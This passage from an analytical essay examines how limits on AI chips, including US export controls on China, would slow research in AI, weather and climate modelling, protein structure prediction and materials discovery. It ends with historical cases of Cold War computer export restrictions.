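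The value of 0.3 for a is also rough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which wages and other labour costs make up about 70 per cent of research spending, but the remaining 30 per cent pays for buildings, chemicals and microscopes as well as computing. If a were 0.1, which seems more likely for a chemistry department, the same tenfold cut would leave output at 53, 79 or 87 per cent. For an AI company, 0.3 may be too low.

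Thompson and colleagues also estimated by what percentage results improve when compute rises by 1 per cent. The estimates range from 0.02 for some weather forecasts to 0.11 for oil. Used as a in the formula with s = 1, they would mean that a tenfold cut in compute reduces output by between 5 and 22 per cent. These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so they don't settle how much output would fall. A chess program rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500, and nobody can say what percentage improvement in meteorology a third of a degree represents.

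### Evidence from AI companies

The most direct attempt to estimate s concerns AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred s from how the companies reacted to changing prices. Over that decade, researchers' pay rose while computing became much cheaper. If companies used far more computing per employee as a result, researchers and computing must be easy to substitute for each other.

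They estimated s at about 2.6, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. They then tried a second version, which assumes that a company needs experiments nearly as large as its best models, so each useful experiment takes more compute every year. That version gave an estimate of −0.1. In the model, s can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

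A talented team might get by with less computing power, because it can design its experiments carefully, run them at small scale and discard bad ideas early. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, so someone eventually has to run the large test.

The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the compute each company used for research. They took estimates of the compute used to train finished models and assumed that research used a third as much, in every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption particularly weakens the second estimate, which holds training compute fixed. Research compute is then fixed too, and only the number of employees can vary, so the estimate reveals little about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong for a related reason. Their employee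 counts also mix researchers with sales and office staff, and much of their pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

The first estimate has somewhat better data behind it, but taking the size of the companies' best models into account changed it completely, which shouldn't have happened if it described the companies correctly. DeepSeek, the only company in the sample under American chip controls, contributes only two years of data. The price of a chip is also a poor guide to its value for a company that isn't allowed to buy it.

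So s for AI research could be well above or well below 1, and a figure for AI companies wouldn't apply to meteorology or chemistry. Better evidence for those fields comes from what their researchers do with computers and what else they have to wait for.

### Weather, climate and fusion

Weather forecasting used to be the clearest example of a science that depended on computing power. Forecasters know the equations, new measurements arrive every hour, and a finer grid gives a better forecast. According to the literature that Thompson and colleagues review, a global model with grid boxes one kilometre wide and much more detail in each would need about 2,000 times the computing power of the models then in use.

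In 2023 a team at Huawei, a sanctioned company, published Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model that learned from 39 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, reported that it beat the leading European physics model on the measures they tested. Each of its four networks took about 16 days to train on 192 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and the trained model produces a forecast in seconds on one chip. The V100 dates from 2017 and has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,000, which is too low for a chip of its size to fall under the American export controls.

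Pangu-Weather was trained on 39 years of data from the European weather centre, which had used a physics model and a supercomputer to fill the gaps between measurements and then made the result freely available. The model greatly reduced the computing needed for a forecast, but it relied on computing that others had already done.

Climate scientists have less scope for this shortcut. They want to know how the atmosphere will behave with more carbon dioxide than any instrument has recorded, so they have no archive of right answers to learn from. They also simulate decades or centuries rather than ten days, so they have to use larger boxes and approximate clouds that are smaller than a box. Of the fields compared here, climate modelling is probably the most directly affected by a lack of large 64-bit machines. Climate scientists can partly compensate by running simulations for longer on less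 powerful machines, because a projection for 2080 loses little of its value if it arrives three months late, unlike a forecast for tomorrow.

Fusion research uses similar machines to simulate turbulence in the hot gas, or plasma, inside a reactor. The simulations help physicists choose which reactor to build, but a large reactor takes years to build and costs billions of dollars, and only the finished reactor can prove that the design works. Computing power is very useful at the design stage if better simulations keep physicists from building the wrong reactor, but even ten times as many chips wouldn't speed up construction.

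### Protein models and the 12-million limit

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins use AI chips rather than 64-bit supercomputers, so the November 2026 limit on rented computing power could affect them more. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages of training, but the paper's main text and methods don't give the number of chips.

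OpenFold3-preview 2, an open model of the same type as AlphaFold 3, gives a good idea of the scale. According to *STORM* (2026), it trained for 14 days on 256 H100s. Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so the cluster totals about 4.1 million, a third of the 12 million that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. *MegaFold* (La, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller figure for this kind of model, 11 days on 128 chips. That figure may be for an earlier AlphaFold, since *FastFold* (2022) also gives 11 days as the training time for the original.

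The limit is generous for work of this size because it doesn't restrict how long the chips run. Training OpenFold3-preview 2 took 86,016 chip-hours. The 757 H100s that fit under the limit could do that in under five days if they worked together as efficiently as the chips in the original run. A group with the whole allowance to itself could therefore repeat the training about six times a month, which would be useful because developers usually go through many failed or partial runs before the one they publish.

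For a laboratory in China that can't rent abroad, the restriction on importing chips matters much more. One standard server with eight H100s would need about fifteen months for the same training. A graduate student might train one model this way but could hardly develop a new method. A group's ability to build such models therefore depends on whether it has eight chips or 256, and is hardly affected by the difference between 256 and 100,000 that dominates the debate about AI companies.

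Earlier protein models needed even less. *OpenProteinSet* reports a replication of AlphaFold 2 trained on 44 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 2 per cent of the limit. On 90 test structures, the replication averaged 73.8 out of 100, against 74.6 for the original, a difference within the margin of error. It used the original's trained weights to generate part of the training data, because doing that from scratch would have cost too much. According to Epoch AI, the largest models that learn from protein sequences, as language models learn from text, use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold.

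TPP is also the wrong measure for some of this work. AlphaFold 3 compares every part of a molecule with every pair of other parts, so the memory it needs grows roughly with the cube of the molecule's length. La and colleagues found that a common open version ran out of memory in training at about 590 amino acids, the units of a protein, and that adding chips in the usual way didn't help. They also found that the system spent 38 per cent of its time preparing data, mostly on ordinary processors while the AI chips often sat idle, so a laboratory with faster AI chips would still have to wait for that step.

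More compute also cannot replace missing experiments. Some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peaked early in training and then got worse, which Abramson and colleagues attribute mostly to the small number of known structures of the relevant kind. The model had begun to memorise its examples, and more chips would only have sped this up. It needed more structures, which laboratories work out with X-rays or electron microscopes, often over months.

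Most biologists never train such a model, and running one is cheap. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which tested AlphaFold 3 on different types of chip, reports that 7,426 runs in nine of its experiments cost about $1,170 at list or planned prices, or 16 cents each. A biologist who can use DeepMind's free server and published predictions gets most of the benefit without owning a chip. The server allowed 30 predictions a day when *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* described it, and DeepMind has published over 214 million predicted structures from the earlier model.

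Five runs are enough for most molecules, but Abramson and colleagues found that predictions of how an antibody binds to its target were still improving after 1,000. At 16 cents a run, 1,000 runs cost $160 per antibody. A company screening 10,000 candidates would pay $1.6 million, so a shortage of chips would certainly affect its work.

### AI models that do research

Until recently, most pure mathematicians could have ignored chip controls. They work with paper, conversation and the occasional calculation on a laptop, so *a* was close to zero. Large general AI models have begun to change that. In October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model OpenAI had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

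The number of manuscripts doesn't measure their importance, and OpenAI has warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even a checked proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the definitions as entered. Mathematicians still have to judge whether a theorem is interesting and whether its formal statement matches what they meant. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product, so independent specialists' assessments will be better evidence of the work's value than the number of manuscripts.

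AI agents have done less well in fields without automatic checks. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. This suggests that judgement was scarcer than computing power in that kind of work, though two cases prove little and newer models have come out since.

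Where AI models can do research, a company needs a very large cluster to train one and then more chips to run it. Whitfill and Wu include this in their formula by adding AI researchers to human ones. The number of AI researchers equals the compute available to run them, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms and divided by the compute each AI researcher requires.

This removes the main way of coping with a chip shortage. In the earlier example, a country with a tenth of the compute kept all its scientists. If AI systems did all the thinking and every experiment were a computation, having a tenth of the chips would reduce both C and L to a tenth. The formula would then give a tenth of the output for any value of s.

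No science is like that yet, and most can't be, because their experiments need laboratories, telescopes or hospitals. AI research comes closest, but even there, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour among the possible bottlenecks, alongside compute for experiments and training. If AI can do nine of ten necessary tasks, progress still depends on how fast people do the tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the same idea into its model, in which research tasks are complements and progress gradually shrinks the share that only people can do. Mathematics may face fewer such limits than most subjects, since a computer can check a proof in Lean without a physical experiment.

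Who owns the largest clusters therefore matters even to a mathematician who owns no chips. She can subscribe to a model, but what she gets depends on how much compute went into it and whether the company will sell to her. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. A mathematician in Shanghai can instead download a leading Chinese model, which ChinaTalk estimates is six or seven months behind. Even a six-month lag could decide who proves a theorem first, and export controls could widen it.

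### Better methods, cheaper chips and other shortages

Programmers can often get the same result from fewer chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a company with a tenth of the compute it wanted could reach the performance it had hoped for in a little over two years.

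Its rivals would also improve their methods during those two years. If both countries learn the same methods, both do more with the chips they have and the ratio between them stays the same. Efficiency therefore compensates well for a shortage when the goal is fixed, such as a reliable five-day forecast or a useful battery model, but poorly when the goal is to be first. A country under controls can gain on its rival only if it finds methods that the rival doesn't adopt, which is difficult because scientists tend to publish their methods.

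Claims of faster software also need checking, because some of them involve using more chips at once. *FastFold* cut AlphaFold's training time from 11 days to under three, but the cost fell by only 20 per cent. Most of the time saved came from spreading the work over as many as 512 chips, which a laboratory with eight cannot do. *MegaFold* comes closer to a real saving, because it cut the time for each training step by up to 42 per cent on the same Nvidia chips.

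Computing also gets cheaper every year. Thompson and colleagues give this as the main reason costs rose more slowly than computing power in the activities they studied. A country under export controls benefits less, because the price per calculation falls mainly through new chips. It still benefits as older chips age. The V100s that trained Pangu-Weather were among the most powerful chips in the world in 2017, and a university can now buy them second-hand.

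Researchers don't usually name chips as their main constraint. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) reports a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. More of them credited talented people than compute as the key to their success, and more would have spent extra money on hiring than on compute. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough of it. The survey predates the boom in large language models, and its respondents worked in the United States, where anyone with money could buy an A100. It may also miss some of the effect of scarce chips, because people choose research questions to suit the equipment they have. A researcher who gave up on large models years ago for lack of chips, and now works on a problem that a desktop can handle, would truthfully answer that compute isn't holding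 her back.

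## Materials discovery: where chips matter and where laboratories do

In January 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, presented a new solid electrolyte, the part of a battery through which charged atoms travel. Their computers had narrowed 32 million candidate materials to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then made and tested the most promising one, and the project produced a working battery in under nine months. The screening would have taken longer with fewer chips, but how much this would have delayed the battery depends on what took up the rest of the nine months.

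### Calculating whether a material could exist

Before making a compound, chemists usually calculate whether its atoms would stay in the intended arrangement. A density functional theory (DFT) program starts by guessing how the electrons are distributed around the atoms. It calculates the forces that this distribution would exert on each electron, uses them to calculate a new distribution, and repeats until the distribution stops changing. This gives the energy of the arrangement and the force on every atom. The program then moves the atoms slightly in the direction of the forces and repeats the whole calculation until they settle.

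A compound with low energy can still be unstable, because the same atoms might have even lower energy in some other combination. Suppose a compound has an energy of −3.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and the most stable mixture of known compounds with the same ingredients has −3.05. The compound is then 0.05 eV per atom above the "convex hull", the line that joins the most stable combinations, and it could release energy by breaking up. Some materials above the hull last anyway, such as diamond, which is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. Researchers therefore often keep candidates up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull.

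One DFT calculation typically takes hours. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) reports that computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take eight times as long. DFT programs run well on ordinary processors, which also handled the field's biggest computing job, OMol25, a collection of over 100 million calculations on molecules that Meta and its partners published in 2025. It took about six billion core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour), and anyone can download the results.

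### Models that imitate the calculation

AI chips become important at the next stage, when researchers want millions of calculations instead of one. To see how lithium moves through an electrolyte, they simulate the atoms in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a billionth of a second takes a million steps. If each step took an hour, DFT would need 114 years.

Researchers therefore train models, called machine-learned interatomic potentials or force models, to predict the energies and forces that DFT would give. Wood and colleagues' small model can run 16 steps a second for a thousand atoms on one H100, so it would finish the same simulation in about 17 hours.

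The main public training set for solid materials is Open Materials 2024 (OMat24), from Meta. Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024) describe its 118 million structures with DFT results in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*. They took known and predicted crystals, displaced the atoms or heated them in simulation, and recalculated the energy and forces. Models trained on earlier datasets, which contained mostly atoms at rest, underestimated the forces on atoms that had moved. UMA, Meta's next family of models, was trained on 459 million structures, including molecules and catalysts.

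Force models vary widely in how many chips they need. Most of the chip counts below come from *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The figures for MACE-MP-0 come from *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), and those for Tuga-FF from *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026). *ILMlip* (2026) describes a family of models, each trained on a single chip. The last column compares each cluster with the 12 million TPP limit on renting to Chinese companies.

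| Model | Year | Chips used at once | Chip-hours | Share of the rental limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | 2023 | 1 A100 | 200 | under 0.1% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 2024 | 40 to 80 H100s | 2,600 | 5 to 11% |
| Meta's eqV2-M, trained on OMat24 | 2024 | 64 A100s | 9,200 | 3% |
| Meta's UMA-M | 2025 | 128, then 256 H200s | 129,000 | 34% |
| MatRIS-L | 2026 | 128 A800s | not given | 5% |
| PET | 2026 | 512 H100s | not given | 68% |
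| SevenNet-Omni | 2026 | 8 H200s | not given | 1% |
| Tuga-FF | 2026 | 7 H100s | 1,500 to 1,700 | 1% |
| ILMlip | 2026 | 1 B200 | 46 for the first training stage of three models together | 0.3% |

Every cluster in the table fits under the limit, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips abroad to train any of these models if the data centre's other Chinese customers left enough of the allowance unused. With the whole allowance, the company could train UMA-M in about a week.

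The chips are harder to get in China, where Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 even though it is eligible for a licence. A group with one server of eight H100s would need about 22 months to train UMA-M, which is impractical, but could train Tuga-FF in nine days. If the 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes are known to have bought were all as good as H100s and worked together, they could train UMA-M in about three months. So the controls make the largest models in this field hard to train, but an ordinary department can still train useful ones.

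Meta also withholds its finished model, UMA, from China, Russia and Belarus, though it offers the weights for download in most of the world. (A group called OneScience-Sugon hosts a page also named *UMA*, which may be its own version.) Meta's OMat24 dataset is open to everyone under a Creative Commons licence, so a Chinese institute can train a substitute on it. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, repeating Meta's final training run would cost about $390,000. Failed attempts would add to that sum, which is large for a professor but small for a national laboratory.

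### What a bigger force model can't fix

More chips would make these models better copies of DFT, but DFT has errors of its own. The best model that Barroso-Luque and colleagues trained on OMat24 predicts compounds' energy above the hull with an average error of 0.018 eV per atom relative to DFT. For 222 compounds with good laboratory measurements, DFT with OMat24's settings gave formation energies that differed from those measurements by an average of 0.055 eV per atom, even after corrections fitted to the same compounds. The DFT error is larger, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because some of that error cancels when researchers compare similar compounds.

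The OMat24 dataset also leaves out surfaces and missing atoms, which catalysts and batteries depend on, and its calculations start every magnetic material with the atoms' magnetic moments pointing the same way. For one type of model, errors stopped falling once the training set reached about 100 million structures. Researchers would need different data to improve that model much further, perhaps from more accurate calculations. Those would take more computing, but a good part of it could run on ordinary processors.

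A simulation model's reliability can matter more than its speed. *UniFFBench* (2025) tested universal force models against experimental measurements and found that the slowest took about four times as long per step as the fastest. But some models' simulations often failed before finishing, and with those failures included, practical efficiency differed by a factor of more than 53. A laboratory that is short of chips can recover a lot of lost time by choosing a reliable model.

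### Proposing millions of candidates

Google DeepMind's GNoME project used this kind of prediction at large scale. DeepMind generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals and creating new arrangements, selected the promising ones with a neural network, checked them with DFT, and retrained the network on the results. In November 2023 it announced 2.2 million structures that appeared stable compared with previously known materials. About 380,000 of them remained on the hull when the new structures were also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

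Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 380,000 predicted materials in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Many differed only trivially from known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that scientists around the world had made hundreds of the predicted materials. That is a fair defence of GNoME's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the materials are useful, because a stable material can have no interesting properties.

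GNoME is also weak evidence that discovery needs huge clusters. According to Zhou and colleagues, its force model was trained on four of Google's TPUv3 chips, which date from 2018. The DFT checks took far more computing than that training.

MatterGen, which Microsoft introduced a month after GNoME, starts from the property that the user wants. Microsoft's researchers trained it much like an image generator. They took real crystals, scrambled the elements, the atoms' positions and the shape of the repeating cell, and trained the model to reverse the scrambling. Given a random arrangement of atoms, the model turns it step by step into a plausible crystal. With some extra training, it can aim for a certain chemical make-up, magnetism or stiffness.

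Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2023) used density functional theory (DFT) to check 1,024 structures generated by their model, MatterGen. Three-quarters were within 0.1 eV per atom of the convex hull, the energy threshold for stability, but only 3 per cent were below it, so the model's apparent success depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In compounds of five elements, MatterGen found more structures on the hull from 10,240 attempts than random search did from 600,000. A laboratory using MatterGen instead of random search would have needed about a sixtieth as many candidates, a larger reduction than most chip shortages would cause in its computing power.

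MatterGen's training set had 607,684 structures, about a 170th of OMat24's. Training it probably took little computing power compared with the entries in the table above, though developers usually make many more passes through a small dataset than a large one. Running it also takes very little. Microsoft's package on PyPI, a public software library, includes the trained weights and has experimental support for Apple's own processors, and the Chinese platform GitLink carries a copy. A ban on advanced chips would hardly slow a Chinese chemist using MatterGen to generate candidate materials.

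### Making the material and proving what it is

Calculating that a material is stable doesn't show how to make it. To make a typical oxide, a chemist mixes powders, presses them, heats them in a furnace for hours or days, and often grinds and reheats them several times. The powders may form a different compound first and then stop reacting. The chemist then X-rays the sample and compares the pattern of reflections with the one expected from the intended crystal. If they don't match, the chemist changes the temperature or the ingredients and tries again.

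The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automates this routine. Robots weigh and mix powders, load furnaces and take the X-ray patterns. Software proposes recipes based on published ones, identifies the products, and revises recipes that fail. In November 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as novel.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued mainly that the software had fitted some X-ray patterns badly, so it wasn't clear what the samples contained, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disorder that the predictions had ignored.

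Disorder means that two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Standard DFT calculations use a small repeating cell with one definite element in each position. A program may therefore list a compound with alternating tantalum and chromium as a new material when chemists have known the disordered version for decades. When a laboratory tries to make the new material in a furnace, the two elements mix and form the known compound.

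Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can do. The A-Lab did run for 17 days and produce many samples close to its targets, so that part of the claim still holds. But both sides agree that identifying the samples still required an expert, and faster chips wouldn't have removed that need.

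The same difficulty arose with MatterGen. Its developers asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals, and their partners made one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆. Microsoft reports a measured value of 169 gigapascals, which is fairly close. But the sample was disordered, and *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* argues that it was a compound first described in 1972 that MatterGen had reproduced from its training data. If so, the experiment is evidence that MatterGen can hit a target property, but little evidence that it can find anything new.

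### A study that collapsed

In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for six months seemed to be a direct measurement of AI's effect on a working materials laboratory. It described more than a thousand scientists at a large American company, some of whom had received an AI tool earlier than others. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more new product prototypes. Well-known economists praised the study, and newspapers and policy papers cited it.

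In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The student had already left the university.

The episode matters to the argument over chips because the 44 per cent figure could have been used to support the claim that less computing means fewer new materials. Without it, there is no trustworthy estimate of how much AI speeds up industrial materials research, and so none of how much a lack of AI chips would slow it. The paper's results were also suspiciously convenient, since they showed gains at every stage from discovery to product, while real laboratories tend to be held up at one stage or another.

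### From a sample to a product

A gram of electrolyte powder that conducts lithium well is far from a working battery. Engineers have to make it by the tonne at an acceptable price, with the same purity in every batch. It has to survive contact with the electrodes, damp air in the factory and thousands of charges. Accelerated tests at high temperature save some time, but a carmaker that promises ten years of use will want at least months of data, and regulators and insurers will then require their own.

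John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported the lithium cobalt oxide cathode in 1980, and Sony sold the first battery that used it in 1991. Most of those eleven years were spent finding a safe anode to pair with it and learning to manufacture the whole cell. Simulation can help engineers choose a furnace or predict how a particle cracks, but much of it runs on ordinary processors, so a chip ban would slow the work of turning a material into a product less than it would slow other stages.

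### Chinese and American capacity

China has strong research groups in atomic simulation, and they don't all depend on American models. DP Technology, a Beijing company founded in 2018, grew out of work on DeePMD, one of the first widely used force-model programs. Researchers connected with the company lead an open project to build what they call large atomic models. *Making Room for AI* (2026) describes two generations of these models, DPA-2 and DPA-3. *A Graph Neural Network for the Era of Large Atomistic Models* (2025) makes DPA-3 and its dataset freely available, and its acknowledgements list Chinese state research programmes and the supercomputing centre of the University of Science and Technology of China.

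Zhou and colleagues went further and trained on two Chinese supercomputers. CNIS has about 45,000 accelerators. LineShine belongs to the national centre in Shenzhen, which is on the Entity List. The specifications in the paper imply theoretical peaks of about 1.5 exaflops for CNIS and 2.5 for LineShine in 64-bit arithmetic, or 15 and 25 times the level at which American rules call a machine a supercomputer. El Capitan, the leading American machine in 2025, has a peak of about 2.8. LineShine shows that a listed centre can get a world-class machine. Neither machine proves that China can build one without foreign parts, because outsiders don't know for certain who made the chips and memory.

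Unlike language models, force models need 32-bit numbers for at least part of their training, because small errors in the forces ruin a long simulation. This requirement helps China, because CNIS's accelerators nearly match the H100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (65.5 trillion operations a second against 67 trillion), although they have only about half its total processing performance. Wood and colleagues partly avoided the requirement by doing most of the training in 16 bits and finishing in 32, which restores some of Nvidia's advantage.

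In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, their model was about as good as UMA-M. Its average error for the stiffness of solids was half that of UMA-M, but UMA-M was better on several groups of molecules and reactions. The training data came largely from Meta's open collections. "Due to time and computational constraints", they fully trained only the smallest of three versions and used the bigger ones only to measure how fast the machines ran. This is one of the few places where a shortage of computing power visibly limits Chinese materials research, though it is at the extreme end of the field, and American groups hadn't trained such large force models either.

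China could also compute its own DFT datasets. LineShine has 12.4 million cores. If each did as much work as one of the cores used for OMol25, the whole machine could repeat that dataset's six billion core-hours of calculations in about three weeks. In practice it would take longer, because other users would need the machine too.

Robotic laboratories exist in both countries. In 2023 a robotic chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China searched among more than 3.7 million possible formulas for a catalyst that astronauts could make from Martian rock and use to produce oxygen. The system trained on nearly 30,000 simulated results and 243 real experiments, and it finished in six weeks. The computing replaced many experiments, which is the best reason to think chips matter in this field, but ordinary scientific computers can run simulations of this kind.

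China is well ahead in materials science publications. In 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, counted the most-cited tenth of papers in dozens of technologies. Chinese institutions produced more than half of those on nanoscale materials, and American ones less than a tenth. Citation counts are biased towards big research communities whose members cite one another, and they don't measure which discoveries reach a factory. Even so, they make it hard to argue that Chinese materials science needed American chips to advance.

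President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American research in ten years by connecting the supercomputers, data and experimental facilities of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The mission's priorities include critical materials and semiconductors. Argonne National Laboratory plans a machine for it with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, nearly 400 times as many chips as were used for the force model UMA-M. Materials scientists would struggle to use that many for force models alone. The order also told the department to review its robotic laboratories, which suggests that its drafters didn't expect chips alone to be enough.

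### How long a chip ban could delay a material

With a tenth of the chips, the battery project described at the start would have needed roughly 800 hours of screening instead of 80. That would have added 30 days, or about 11 per cent, to the nine months it took to make a working battery. If the product then took as long to reach shops as Sony's did, 30 days would be less than 1 per cent of the total. The 30-day figure probably overstates the delay, since part of the screening used DFT, and the team could have discarded more candidates early with a model that needs less computing.

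Counting only the extra month of computing could also understate the delay. Computing saves laboratory time by removing bad candidates, so a laboratory with fewer chips may choose worse ones. Suppose each synthesis takes two weeks, and one in ten succeeds when the screening is good. The first success then comes after 20 weeks on average. If weaker screening halves the success rate, the average rises to 40 weeks, and the added 20 weeks are much longer than the extra month of computing.

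Barroso-Luque and colleagues' results give some idea of how much worse screening can get. Of every 100 compounds that their best model picked as stable after training on a small older dataset, about 20 proved unstable in DFT calculations. With OMat24 and further training, the number fell to 7. This large improvement came mainly from data that a Chinese laboratory can download, and from a model that needs dozens of chips at most to train. To cause a comparable loss, a ban would have to keep out even those few chips, and none of the controls so far has come close to doing so.

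Chip restrictions could plausibly delay a single new material by weeks to a few months, in a process that takes years, though nobody has measured the delay. The first effect of a severe shortage would probably be that researchers never look for some materials, since they choose problems to suit their equipment. That effect is much harder to measure than a delay in developing a particular product, such as a battery.

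### What would make chips matter more

Chipmaking materials are the obvious candidate for an exception, because a better one would help China make more chips and so weaken the controls. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) used MatterGen to search for compounds of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen. Intel has used hafnium-based insulators in its transistors since 2007, and one form of hafnium oxide is attractive for memory because it can hold an electrical state. Its energy is only about 0.05 eV per atom above that of the most stable form, so the researchers asked MatterGen for structures up to about 0.1 eV above the hull.

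A search through three elements takes little computing. The slow part comes afterwards, when a factory must deposit the material in layers a few nanometres thick, put the wafers through hundreds of other steps without spoiling it, and check that the devices don't wear out. Chinese factories need advanced deposition and measurement tools for this, many of them American, Japanese or Dutch. Controls on those tools can delay a new chip material by years, far longer than a shortage of AI chips could.

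Automation could make chip shortages matter more for every kind of material, because as robots shorten the laboratory work, computing takes up a larger share of a project's time. If a robotic laboratory did the synthesis and testing in 17 days, the length of the A-Lab's first campaign, the earlier project with 80 hours of screening would take about 20 days. With a tenth of the chips it would take about 50. The shortage that lengthened the human team's project by 11 per cent would make the automated one take two and a half times as long.

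Some of GNoME's developers are turning to automated laboratories. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the project, left DeepMind and co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories whose experiments will train AI models. DeepMind has announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, which gives it an advantage in the machinery for such laboratories. It could end up with more robotic laboratories than the United States but too few chips to run the AI models that direct them. Chip controls would then slow its materials research much more than they do now.

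The A-Lab makes powders and takes their X-ray patterns, but it doesn't build batteries or test them over a thousand charge cycles. A cell that needs three hours to charge and discharge takes four months to complete a thousand cycles, however many chips or robots the laboratory has.

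## What happened to research when computing power was withheld

Estimates of how long a chip shortage would delay a new material depend on guesses about how researchers would respond. The United States and its allies have refused to sell computers to other countries' scientists since the Cold War, so there is also some direct evidence of how researchers respond. Those scientists usually found a replacement within a few years, but it was often less capable than the machine they had wanted or relied on other imported parts.

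### Cold War limits on computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, a committee that agreed on which goods its members would not sell to communist countries. It restricted transistors as early as the mid-1950s, according to *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Governments also restricted computers, largely because physicists use them to simulate nuclear explosions.

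In the 1960s American officials restricted computer exports even to an ally, France. They refused to let IBM and Control Data, which made the fastest scientific computers of the time, supply France's atomic energy commission while it was trying to build a hydrogen bomb. France tested one anyway in August 1968. Its physicists had mainly lacked the right design, which they worked out in 1967, and a faster computer would not necessarily have led them to it. In 1966 the French government also set out to create a national computer industry. The company it backed began by selling machines under an American licence, and in the 1970s it merged with a firm partly owned by the American company Honeywell.

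Soviet scientists relied on the BESM-6, a Soviet-designed computer built from 1968 to 1987. It did about a million operations a second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 could do up to 160 million. Soviet engineers also copied IBM's System/360 computers, which let them run many Western programs, but the first copies appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the originals.

The limits affected civilian science. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet weather service a Cyber 76, a machine at least ten times as fast as a BESM-6, because it could also have done military calculations. If the relation between computing power and accuracy that Thompson and colleagues found for American forecasts held in Moscow, having a tenth of the computing power made three-day temperature forecasts worse by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

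*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. The Soviet case fits, since the technology did arrive. But eight years is a long time in computing, and a government that only wants to delay its rival could count that delay as a success.

### India's Cray and the PARAM

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, mainly to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that Indian engineers would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. After long negotiations, they approved only the X-MP/14, which had one processor instead of two. India accepted limits on who could use it and for what.

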